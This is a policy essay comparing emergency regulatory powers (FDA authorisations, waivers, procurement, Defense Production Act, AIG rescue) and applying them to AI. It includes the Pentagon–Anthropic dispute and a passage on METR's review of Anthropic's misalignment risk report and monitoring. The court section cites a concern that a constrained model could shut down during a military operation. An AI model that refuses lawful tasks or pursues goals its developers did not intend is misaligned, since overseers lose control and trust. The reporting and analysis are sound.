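Hydroxychloroquine is an old malaria drug also used for lupus. In March 2020, the case for it against COVID-19 rested on laboratory work and small, uncontrolled reports. The best-known was a non-randomised study of 36 patients by Philippe Gautret and colleagues in Marseille, which the journal retracted in 2024. It left out six treated patients who had not completed the study, including three who had gone into intensive care and one who had died. President Trump had been promoting the drug for over a week when the FDA authorised it for hospital patients who could not join a trial.

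The FDA authorized the vaccine under the same statute nine months later, but by then it had set a stricter standard than the statute required. It announced in June 2020 that it expected a vaccine to prevent at least half of cases, and in October that it wanted a median of two months' safety data after the final dose. Pfizer and BioNTech's trial randomly assigned about 44,000 people to the vaccine or a placebo.

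| | Hydroxychloroquine | Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised | 28 March 2020 | 11 December 2020 |
| Evidence at the time | Laboratory studies and small case series | Randomised trial with 8 cases of COVID-19 in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group (95 percent efficacy) |
| Public review beforehand | None | The FDA published its analysis, and outside advisers voted 17 to 4 in favour, with one abstention |
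| What came next | In Britain's RECOVERY trial, 25.7 percent of patients on the drug died within 28 days, against 23.5 percent on usual care | Large-scale monitoring found rare heart inflammation, and the FDA added a warning in June 2021 |
| Outcome | Revoked 15 June 2020 | Full approval for ages 16 and over on 23 August 2021 |

The gap in deaths in the RECOVERY trial was too small to show that hydroxychloroquine killed patients, but it ruled out any meaningful benefit.

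In defense of the first decision, hospitals had no proven treatment in March, and the FDA reversed itself after only 79 days. But the reversal depended on a trial in another country that assigned patients at random from the start and produced a result in about ten weeks. If every country had simply handed out the drug, nobody would have learned so quickly that it did not work. The vaccine trial, with 44,000 people, was too small to detect a very rare side effect, so even that well-supported authorization needed monitoring afterwards.

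### Waiving the rules of Medicare and Medicaid

A waiver suspends a requirement without replacing it. Section 1135 of the Social Security Act lets the health secretary waive certain rules of Medicare, which mainly covers people over 65, and Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes. Two declarations must be in effect at the same time: an emergency or disaster declared by the president, and a public health emergency declared by the secretary. The waivers are meant to keep enough care available and to let providers be paid if they act in good faith but cannot meet the usual rules. The secretary may waive only the requirements listed in the statute, such as the conditions hospitals must meet to take part in the programs, and must notify Congress at least two days beforehand.

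Azar's COVID-19 waivers took effect on 15 March 2020 and applied retroactively from 1 March. Small rural hospitals could exceed their usual limit of 25 beds. From November 2020, approved hospitals could treat acutely ill inpatients at home, although Medicare normally requires nurses on the premises around the clock. Congress also added telehealth to the list of things the secretary could waive. Medicare had mostly paid for remote appointments only when rural patients travelled to a clinic for them, but it now paid for them in patients' homes across the country.

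Most of the waivers ended with the public health emergency on 11 May 2023. A December 2020 law permanently allowed Medicare patients to receive mental health care by telehealth at home, subject to periodic in-person visits that Congress has since postponed. For other care, Congress has repeatedly extended telehealth coverage at home for limited periods, most recently to the end of 2027. It has also extended hospital care at home to 2030. When an extension ran out on 1 October 2025, during a government shutdown, coverage for many home telehealth appointments lapsed for six weeks.

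The mental health provision is still a good example of how an emergency measure can legitimately become permanent. Officials tried it under a temporary power, and the legislature then adopted it by an ordinary vote. By contrast, an interim rule that nobody finalises becomes permanent without such a decision.

### Evidence, publication and expiry

The two drug cases suggest that an agency should publish its standard of evidence before it knows which product or company will benefit. The FDA published its vaccine standard before the trial results arrived, so officials could not easily lower it to fit the data. The standard should be higher when a measure exposes many healthy people to risk and lower when waiting is dangerous. If officials must act on weak evidence, they can require a proper trial as a condition.

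Publishing an analysis takes little time. The FDA released its analysis of the vaccine two days before its advisers met. An agency that has no time to estimate costs before issuing an interim rule could be required to publish an estimate within, say, 60 days.

Expiry rules vary widely. Interim final rules and emergency use authorizations usually have no end date. A section 1135 waiver lapses after 60 days or when the emergency ends, but the secretary can renew it. A short period is a weak check if the official who holds the power can also renew it. The secretary renewed the COVID-19 public health emergency every 90 days for more than three years. A bill described by the Congressional Research Service would instead make an interim rule expire after 180 days unless the agency had begun the ordinary procedure. An agency would then have to defend a useful rule in public to keep it.

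Several signs suggest that a shortcut is failing:

- An agency cites good cause for problems it has known about for months.
- It adds changes that the emergency does not require, as the Labor Department did.
- It collects comments and never answers them.
- An authorization stays in place long after the crisis, although ordinary approval is possible.

The last sign needs careful interpretation. Some COVID-19 vaccine authorizations lasted until August 2025, more than two years after the public health emergency ended in May 2023. Ending them all with the emergency would have denied young children the vaccines that the FDA had not yet approved for them. A better test is whether anyone was working towards ordinary approval in the meantime.

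### Emergency rules for AI

The good cause exception would apply to an AI rule like any other. An agency could plausibly argue that notice would defeat the purpose of some rules, because a developer who learned of a coming ban on publishing a model's weights could publish them the same day. This case resembles the price freezes more than the construction projects. The agency would still need evidence that developers were likely to publish before the ban took effect.

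The agency's greater difficulty would be explaining its delay. Governments have known about many of the risks for years, and a court may ask why the agency did not consult the public earlier. One answer is for an agency with the necessary legal authority to take public comments now on a standby rule that would take effect only if a defined event occurred, such as the theft of a frontier model. The agency could then act quickly and would already have a public record.

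Emergency use authorization is a less direct model because it relaxes a ban on selling unapproved drugs. In the United States, a developer generally needs no federal approval to release a general-purpose model, so an emergency measure would more often impose a restriction. The FDA's test could be reversed so that officials would have to show that a model may cause serious harm, that restricting it would do more good than harm, and that no adequate ordinary measure was available. But "may cause serious harm" could be as easy to satisfy as "may be effective" was for hydroxychloroquine. The same safeguards would therefore matter, including published reasons and a test that could prove the officials wrong. Section 1135 is a closer fit when the government wants to use AI in an emergency. During a large cyberattack, the government might waive procurement rules so that hospitals could quickly adopt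 an AI system that repairs their software.

A drug also has a fixed composition. People received essentially the same vaccine that had been tested in the trial, so the trial's result still applied. But a developer can retrain an AI model after a test, change its instructions or connect it to new tools, and any of these may change what it does. An authorization would have to name a version and state which changes require a new test. As a partial precedent, the FDA has had express power since 2022 to approve a plan for future changes to a medical device, including one that uses AI, so that the maker need not apply again for each planned change. Even an unchanged product can become unsuitable when its surroundings change. In April 2021 the FDA revoked its authorization of bamlanivimab, an antibody treatment for COVID-19, because new variants resisted it. A safe AI model could likewise become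 dangerous if someone found a way around its safeguards.

The vaccine trial mainly measured how many people in each group fell ill with COVID-19. A general-purpose model has no single measure like this. People use it to write software, give medical advice and run experiments, and a good result in one area is weak evidence about another. Researchers can run randomised trials on narrower questions, such as whether novices with access to a model do better at a laboratory task. But trials cannot measure the rate of disasters that have never happened, so officials would have to rely more on indirect evidence and judgement.

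Revoking an authorization may not work either if the model's weights have been released, because nobody can recall copies that thousands of people have downloaded. A hospital can stop giving a drug, and a company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers. Officials should therefore demand stronger evidence before permitting an open release than before permitting a hosted service.

Governments would need to rethink time limits too. The FDA took 21 days to authorise the vaccine after Pfizer applied. If AI progressed at ten times its normal speed, as assumed earlier, 21 days would bring about seven months' worth of progress, and a 180-day interim rule would span nearly five years' worth. An emergency AI rule could instead lapse on a set date or when a clearly more capable model appeared, whichever came first. Officials would then have to reassess the rule when the facts had changed,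 but they would need enough skilled staff to repeat the assessment every few weeks.

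## Depending on private companies for knowledge and capacity

Officials who must reassess an emergency AI rule every few weeks need people who can test models, and most of those people work for the companies that build them. Governments have faced the same problem in wars, financial crises and pandemics. Companies know their own products and inventories better than any regulator does, and they pay skilled staff more. They also own the factories, because few governments keep spare vaccine plants for emergencies.

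A government that depends on private companies for knowledge and capacity may overpay for them. In an invented example, a service is worth $500 million to a government in a crisis and costs the supplier $50 million to provide. A government with no alternative might pay anything up to $500 million. If its own staff could do the work for $120 million, it would refuse to pay more than that, so having those staff lowers the maximum price even if they never do the work. Outside experts may also favour their employers, and officials who always hire outsiders never learn to do the work themselves.

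### Executives on a dollar a year

In both world wars, the US government recruited business executives to organise war production. They kept their company salaries, and the government paid them a dollar a year because federal law generally barred agencies from accepting free labour. They knew which factories could make what, and few civil servants did. American plants built about 6,000 aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944.

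The arrangement also left officials dependent on companies for information. In 1940 Alcoa was the only American producer of primary aluminium, and defence officials accepted its assurance that supply was adequate. By the following spring aircraft makers were short of the metal. A Senate committee under Harry Truman criticised the officials, and in January 1942 it likened dollar-a-year men to lobbyists. Donald Nelson, who had come from the retailer Sears to run the War Production Board, replied that he could not recruit enough able people on government salaries. He kept the dollar-a-year men but barred them from decisions directly affecting their own companies, though a steel executive could still make policy for the steel industry.

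Between June 1940 and September 1944, the US government awarded $175 billion in prime contracts, about two thirds of it to 100 companies. That is weak evidence of favouritism, because big companies had the plants and engineers that the army needed. The government's remedy for its dependence on Alcoa for aluminium was to pay for new smelters and, after the war, to sell or lease many of them to two of Alcoa's competitors.

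### BlackRock and the Federal Reserve

In 2008 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent about $73 billion to three companies it had set up to hold troubled assets from the investment bank Bear Stearns and the insurer AIG. The New York Fed had no staff who could value and manage such complicated securities, so it hired the asset manager BlackRock without competitive bidding. BlackRock was also trading similar securities for other clients.

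In its 2011 audit of the Fed's emergency lending, GAO counted 103 contracts with outside firms, worth $659 million. The reserve banks had awarded eight of the ten largest without competition, mainly because of urgency. GAO also found that the New York Fed had relied on contract terms to control conflicts of interest and had no comprehensive policy on them until 2010. The portfolios did well, and all three loans were repaid with interest by the end of 2012.

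In March 2020 the New York Fed again hired BlackRock without a competition, this time to run new programmes for buying corporate debt. The Fed planned to buy exchange-traded funds (baskets of securities that trade like shares) as part of this work. BlackRock was by then the largest seller of these funds, and its own made up nearly half of the Fed's early fund purchases. To address this conflict of interest, BlackRock agreed in the contract to charge no management fee on the fund holdings and to refund what it earned on its own funds. The Fed published the terms and said it would put the work out to tender later. BlackRock could still benefit, because the Fed's buying supported the price of funds that BlackRock sold to other investors.

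The Fed did build its own capacity in one area. In 2009 it paid four outside managers, including BlackRock, to buy government-backed mortgage securities. It dropped some of them within months, and in March 2010 its own traders began making the purchases.

### Operation Warp Speed

Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines, began in May 2020. The government mainly used advance purchases, ordering doses before anyone knew whether a vaccine worked so that companies would start large-scale manufacturing during the trials instead of after them.

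| Company | Initial purchase or development deal | Doses | Result in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer-BioNTech | $1.95bn | 100 million | Authorised December 2020 |
| Moderna | $1.5bn, plus about $1bn for development | 100 million | Authorised December 2020 |
| Johnson & Johnson | About $1bn | 100 million | Authorised February 2021 |
| Novavax | $1.6bn | 100 million | Authorised July 2022 |
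| AstraZeneca | Up to $1.2bn | 300 million | Never authorised |
| Sanofi-GSK | Up to $2.1bn | 100 million | Never authorised |

Backing six candidates meant the government did not depend on one company's success. The contracts also divided the risk differently. Pfizer funded its own development and would be paid only for doses it delivered after authorisation, while Moderna received public money throughout.

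The government gave up some of its usual rights to get vaccines quickly. Several deals, including Pfizer's, used a flexible form of contract outside the normal procurement rules, and Pfizer's omitted standard federal claims on inventions. Pfizer's price also rose after the vaccine succeeded, from $19.50 a dose in the first order to about $24 in July 2021 and about $30.50 in June 2022, although the last order included a reformulated vaccine.

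### Britain's priority lane

In spring 2020, British hospitals were running short of masks and gowns, and about 15,000 suppliers offered to sell them. Officials set up a high-priority lane for offers that came through ministers, members of parliament and senior officials, which they assumed were more credible.

The National Audit Office, which audits British public spending, reported in November 2020 that 47 of the 493 suppliers in the priority lane (9.5 percent) had won contracts, compared with 104 of 14,892 (0.7 percent) in the ordinary lane. Suppliers in the priority lane were therefore almost 14 times as likely to succeed. Some of that gap could reflect better offers, but officials had recorded who made the referral in fewer than half the cases, so auditors could not check the theory behind the lane. In a later report, the office counted 115 contracts, worth £3.8 billion, with 51 priority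 suppliers. Officials had awarded 46 of those contracts before a formal system of financial and other checks was in place.

The High Court ruled in January 2022 that the government had broken its duty to treat bidders equally by operating the lane. The government could lawfully buy without a tender, but it could not give some offers faster attention merely because of who had sent them. The judge also found that the two suppliers at issue would very probably have won their contracts anyway, and granted no remedy. In an earlier case, the court had held that the health secretary unlawfully failed to publish contract notices on time.

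The health department wrote off £8.7 billion of the £12.1 billion it spent on protective equipment in 2020–21. More than half of the write-off reflected a later fall in market prices, which any panicked buyer would have suffered, but some of the equipment was unusable. In October 2025 the High Court ordered PPE Medpro, a priority-lane supplier that had gone into administration the day before, to pay back £122 million for gowns it had not shown to be sterile.

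### What private capacity saved

Defenders of these arrangements can reply that delay is dangerous too. In a widely cited model, Oliver Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated that Covid-19 vaccines prevented 14 to 20 million deaths worldwide in their first year. John Ioannidis and colleagues (2025) put the figure much lower, at about 2.5 million by the end of 2024. Even on the lower estimate, a government that waited until it owned a vaccine factory would have caused enormous harm. Similarly, a week's delay in March 2008 could have let Bear Stearns collapse.

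Governments had strong reasons to use companies but weaker reasons for the way they chose and supervised them. The priority lane moved some suppliers up a queue but did not increase the total amount of equipment bought. Publishing BlackRock's contract or recording a referral would have taken only hours.

### The US centre that tests AI models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department, is the US government's main office for testing frontier models. The administration renamed it in 2026 to put "Super Intelligence" in its title. It has roughly 30 staff, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that Congress allots it $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency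 we need* puts the center's funding at $15 million, including a government loan, and reports that the British institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff.

The gap with the companies is far larger. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. At that rate, the centre's $15 million would have lasted little more than a day.

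The American centre's weakness goes beyond money. It tests companies' models under voluntary agreements, and nobody has to act on the results. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, having renegotiated older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The White House removed one of the centre's directors after four days in April, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. Transformer notes that OpenAI and Anthropic credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities in their mid-2026 models and the American centre with none. That could reflect what the centre was allowed to publish as well as what it was able to find.

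By October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the US AI testing centre to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. Supporters expect the move to bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might tone down findings to suit the industry or the president.

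### What an outside reviewer could check

Private evaluators do some of the work that the government cannot. METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic had concluded that there was a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend.

In the October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's best guess was the same. But METR credited this mostly to the limits of the models' abilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. It also judged Anthropic's monitoring to be weaker than outsiders would think, based on examples missing from the public version.

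Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal report, so they could test whether its conclusions followed from its evidence but not whether the evidence was complete. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

A second METR team had much better access. It spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, using internal data and interviews with about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk had been low but, unlike the company, thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders cannot retrace much of METR's reasoning. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because it said the evidence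 could help competitors, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom governments place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has close social ties to AI companies and too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access. METR's willingness to contradict Anthropic suggests that it can judge independently. The objection about access still stands, because a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

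### When companies find the threat first

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. In their joint statement (Anthropic 2026), the companies say they promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They do not name any algorithm, and they are withholding their methods and when they found the weaknesses.

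Governments used to lead this field. In the 1970s IBM researchers found a powerful way to attack ciphers and kept it secret after talks with the National Security Agency (NSA), which apparently already knew it. Academics didn't publish the method until around 1990. In 2026 the discovery belonged to the companies, and the government's warning of 2 December passed on what they had disclosed.

The public could do little to judge the danger. That day, three federal bodies said in a joint notice that they had found no immediate and widespread threat, while the NSA described "a significant threat" in a notice of its own, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). The same report says Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two notices.

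Secrecy was reasonable because a published attack would help criminals before banks and ministries could replace their systems. Anthropic had published other cryptographic results earlier in the year, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, which affected no system in use. But the December statement also takes a policy position, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from finding the same things. That may be right, but the companies that told officials about the danger had a commercial interest in officials agreeing.

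### A framework the public cannot read

Secrecy is harder to defend when it covers the rules for testing. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would submit frontier models for government review up to 30 days before release. In August the White House declared the framework complete but would not disclose what it contained or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials discussed it with companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reports.

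*White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that some in the industry were worried too. People familiar with the talks told Semafor that companies outside the meeting might stay out of the reviews because they knew too little about them. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), from CBS News, reports that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. A Semafor columnist doubted that the government was hiding much, because methods for testing such models barely existed. That is a reason to publish the framework, since outside researchers could help improve immature tests.

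### Safeguards and what speaks for them

Competitive tenders are slow in a crisis, but a government can hold them beforehand. It could choose several model-testing firms, agree prices with them and call on them when needed. The New York Fed had 12 years to hold a tender between the two emergency mandates it gave BlackRock.

Conflict-of-interest rules add little delay. Nelson's ban is the minimum, and Rasser would add cooling-off periods and several competing evaluators. The rules should also cover informants such as Amazon, which sells its own models and privately supplied the findings that led to the June 2026 order against Anthropic. Someone without a stake should test such a tip, even though it may be accurate.

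Publishing a contract lets outsiders check the price and how conflicts of interest are handled, as they could with the New York Fed's 2020 contracts with BlackRock. An AI testing agreement can state who does the testing, for how long and what happens after a failure, without revealing the details of an attack.

**Secondments** bring in skills quickly. Staff on loan from the NSA or a national laboratory, as Rasser proposes, have no employer in the industry to favour, but their own agencies have to manage without them. Company staff may know more about the newest models, but like the dollar-a-year men, they could favour their employers.

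**In-house testing** lets officials check what companies tell them. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that a well-equipped American centre for this work would cost about $84 million a year. That is less than the government committed to any of the six vaccine makers.

**A right to data** would let evaluators see evidence a company would rather withhold, including evidence about unreleased models. METR's access depends on Anthropic's consent, and a company is most likely to refuse when the evidence would make it look bad. Companies fairly object that the government could leak secrets worth billions, so the right would need secure facilities and penalties for disclosure. It would also need analysts, because 30 people could not do much with the internal records of five frontier developers.

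## Compelling, seizing or rescuing a company

Requiring a company to let the government see its data is one of the milder measures available. In a crisis, the government can also claim a company's output, bar it from public contracts, buy part of it, replace its managers or take it over. The table ranks the US options roughly by how much control the state gains.

| Measure | Legal basis | What the government owes | Way out |
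|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for information | Defense Production Act, Title VII | Nothing | Answer, or challenge the demand in court |
| Priority order | Defense Production Act, Title I | The contract price, but nothing to customers who have to wait | Delivery, or rejection on grounds listed in regulations |
| Exclusion from contracts | Two laws on supply-chain security | Nothing for lost future business | Court challenge, or a decision by the department to lift it |
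| Equity stake | A deal under a spending or lending law | The price of the shares, or a loan | Sale of the shares |
| Conservatorship (officials run the company) | Special laws for banks and housing-finance companies | Usually nothing up front | Return to the owners, or liquidation |
| Seizure | An act of Congress | Just compensation under the Fifth Amendment, normally market value | Return when the need ends |

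Exclusion is hard to place in this ranking. It gives officials no formal control over a company, but the threat of it can change the company's behaviour, and it costs the government nothing.

### The Defense Production Act, title by title

Congress passed the act in 1950, early in the Korean War, with seven titles. Four of them lapsed in 1953: Title II, on requisitioning property, and Titles IV to VI, on prices and wages, labour disputes and credit.

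Title I contains the compulsory powers. The government can put its orders ahead of those of a company's other customers, which it does routinely, even for software. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that the government can also require a company to accept a contract, and can allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions the president considers necessary. Officials used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic, but have hardly used it otherwise. Anyone who wilfully disobeys an order risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

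Title III lets the government pay for new production through loans, purchases and promises to buy. In October 2026 the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million for oil refineries. Two weeks later, Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported that money was also going to a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. The libertarian Cato Institute's *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026) argues that administrations of both parties have stretched "national defense" to subsidise industries they favour.

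Title VII lets the government demand information from companies. President Biden used this power in an October 2023 order to make AI developers report on large training runs, safety tests and the protection of model weights. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finalised a rule for regular reports. Title VII also shields competitors from antitrust law when they cooperate under a government-approved agreement, which AI developers could use to share warnings about dangerous models. The president must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence. Trump made such a finding in June 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*.

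Most of the act is temporary. In February 2026, Rozenshtein wrote that the temporary parts would expire in September. In mid-September, Phillips reported that they would lapse in December, and no further renewal had been reported by 5 December. If they lapse, the government will lose the act's powers to compel orders, fund production and demand information. The provisions on cooperation between competitors and on screening foreign investment will remain in force because Congress made them permanent.

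### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than it gave commercial customers, allowing offensive cyber operations, for example. But the contract still barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically or see how the military used Claude.

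In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses", and in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that similar wording be added to every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI allowed forms of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

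On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

He could have used the act to demand the existing model on new terms. The government would argue that Claude without usage limits is the same product, with the same weights, and that the president may allocate services on any conditions he considers necessary. Anthropic could reply that the limits are part of its service and that it offers nobody an unrestricted version. Regulations under the act let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not accept its regular terms, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power favours the government, though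 neither side could be sure of winning.

Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude would be harder to justify, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Federal agencies have read the act as allowing the government to force companies to make things they do not normally make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, objects that Congress would have needed to state such a power clearly. The Supreme Court has also become wary of vast powers that rest on ambiguous wording. The government's best reply is that the act defines "services" to include the development of critical technology.

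In 2016 a magistrate judge in New York refused to make Apple help the FBI unlock an iPhone, because Congress had not granted that authority. The government would have a stronger basis for compelling an AI developer under the Defense Production Act, which expressly allows compulsion. But an order to retrain a model would also raise a free-speech question, because courts have not settled whether a developer expresses its views through how it trains a model.

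A threat under the act can make a company comply even if no court ever rules on it. Executives who risk prosecution will probably obey first and sue later. By late February, other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work.

### Two designations and two rulings

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Challenges under each law go to a different court, and the two courts disagreed.

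In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. In September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon, in an opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinion in detail.

| | San Francisco, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | A 2018 procurement security law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
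| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product, whatever the motive |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Unconstitutional, since nothing was urgent | Acceptable, since speed mattered and Anthropic was heard later |
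| Result | Designation cancelled, along with the wider bans | Designation stands |

Much of the difference comes from the wording of the two laws. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower definition. But the wording cannot explain why the courts disagreed about the government's motive, because both were judging events from the same few weeks.

Lin had more detailed evidence on this point. The Pentagon's entire rationale was a four-page memo written after Hegseth had publicly announced the result. It came from the official negotiating with Anthropic, although regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. The day after the formal designation, the same official emailed Amodei to say they were "very close" to a deal. Hegseth had also proposed forcing Anthropic to provide its services because they were essential to national defence,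 days before he called the company a danger to national defence.

The government's case is still serious. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority accepted Hegseth's concern that an overly constrained model could shut down and cause a military operation to fail. Anthropic cannot alter a model once the Pentagon has installed it, but it trains every new version, and the Pentagon will need new versions. The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief for the government, argues on grounds of accountability that a company may decline the government's business but should not become embedded in military systems while keeping a private veto over lawful operations.

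At oral argument, Anthropic's lawyer said that if Claude does not meet the Pentagon's needs, the Pentagon can simply decline to buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Lin's order left the Pentagon free to do that. The dispute is about the additional penalties, which Anthropic estimated could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. Circuit, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. The majority's reading would let a future administration pressure any AI supplier in this way without declaring an emergency or paying compensation.

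On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

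### How the government came to own most of AIG

Whereas the Pentagon wanted to change a healthy company's terms, the Federal Reserve in September 2008 faced a company that was about to fail, the insurer AIG. AIG had sold banks protection against losses on mortgage securities. When rating agencies downgraded it on 15 September, the day the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, AIG had to hand over billions of dollars in collateral that it did not have.

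The next day the Fed authorised an emergency loan to AIG of up to $85 billion under section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act. The interest rate was 8.5 percentage points above the benchmark rate for loans between banks. The government would receive 79.9 percent of the company, and AIG had to replace its chief executive. The board had a few hours to accept these terms or file for bankruptcy.

The loan was too small, and the government restructured the rescue several times.

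| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2008 | The Fed offers up to $37.8 billion more |
| November 2008 | The Fed cuts the original loan to $60 billion, the Treasury invests $40 billion under the new rescue law, and the Fed agrees to finance purchases of AIG-linked assets |
| March 2009 | The Treasury commits up to $30 billion more, which takes total support to about $182 billion at its peak |
| January 2011 | AIG repays the Fed's loan, and the Treasury's stake becomes about 92 percent of the common shares |
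| December 2012 | The Treasury sells its last shares |

The Treasury calculates that the government recovered all the money it put into AIG and made another $22.7 billion, including $17.7 billion for the Fed. That figure doesn't account for the risk taxpayers took. The rescue also protected AIG's trading partners, since banks received full face value for securities then worth about half that.

Maurice Greenberg, who had run AIG for decades, thought the government had robbed the company's shareholders. His company Starr International, a large shareholder, sued in 2011 for at least $25 billion. In 2015 Judge Thomas Wheeler of the Court of Federal Claims agreed that the Fed had no legal authority to demand shares in return for a loan, but he awarded nothing, reasoning that AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan and so the shareholders had lost nothing of value. In 2017 an appeals court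 threw out the finding of illegality because the claim belonged to AIG, whose board had decided not to sue. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2018.

So no higher court decided whether the Fed could lawfully take the shares. Wheeler's reasoning on damages would help the government if it rescued an AI company that was about to collapse, but not if it took over a profitable one, whose shares would have kept their value.

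The Fed could not repeat the AIG loan today. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 limits its emergency lending to programmes with broad eligibility, which the Fed's rules define as at least five eligible companies. It also bars loans to insolvent borrowers and requires the Treasury secretary's approval. Another part of the act lets officials take over and wind down a failing financial company, but an AI developer would not normally qualify as one. To rescue a single AI developer, a president would probably need Congress to act or another law that authorises the spending.

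### Public stakes and conservatorship

The government has since bought stakes in companies that were not about to fail. In August 2025 it agreed to take 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly with money that Intel had been due to receive as grants. A month earlier the Pentagon had used the Defense Production Act to invest $400 million in MP Materials, a rare-earth miner.

Some proposals would give the public a share of AI companies outside any emergency. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested in a 2021 essay that large companies pay a yearly tax of 2.5 percent of their market value in shares, with the proceeds going to all adults. People who lose work to AI would then own part of what replaced them. But in a crisis, a government with a large holding would lose money by ordering the company's models offline. A small stake would give it little say over safety,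 and the Intel deal, for example, came with no board seat.

Conservatorship gives the state control without ownership. In September 2008 the Federal Housing Finance Agency took over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which bought and guaranteed much of the country's mortgage debt, under a law Congress had passed that July. The agency assumed the powers of their directors and shareholders. From 2013 the Treasury took nearly all the companies' profits. Shareholders sued, and the Supreme Court held in 2021 that the law allowed this. But a jury later awarded some shareholders $612 million for breach of contract.

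The weakest part of the conservatorship has been the process for ending it. The agency was still conservator in August 2026, when Judge Lin exempted its actions as conservator from the injunction she granted Anthropic. No equivalent law covers AI developers. If Congress wrote one, the law could set a deadline for the conservator to return the company or ask Congress for more time.

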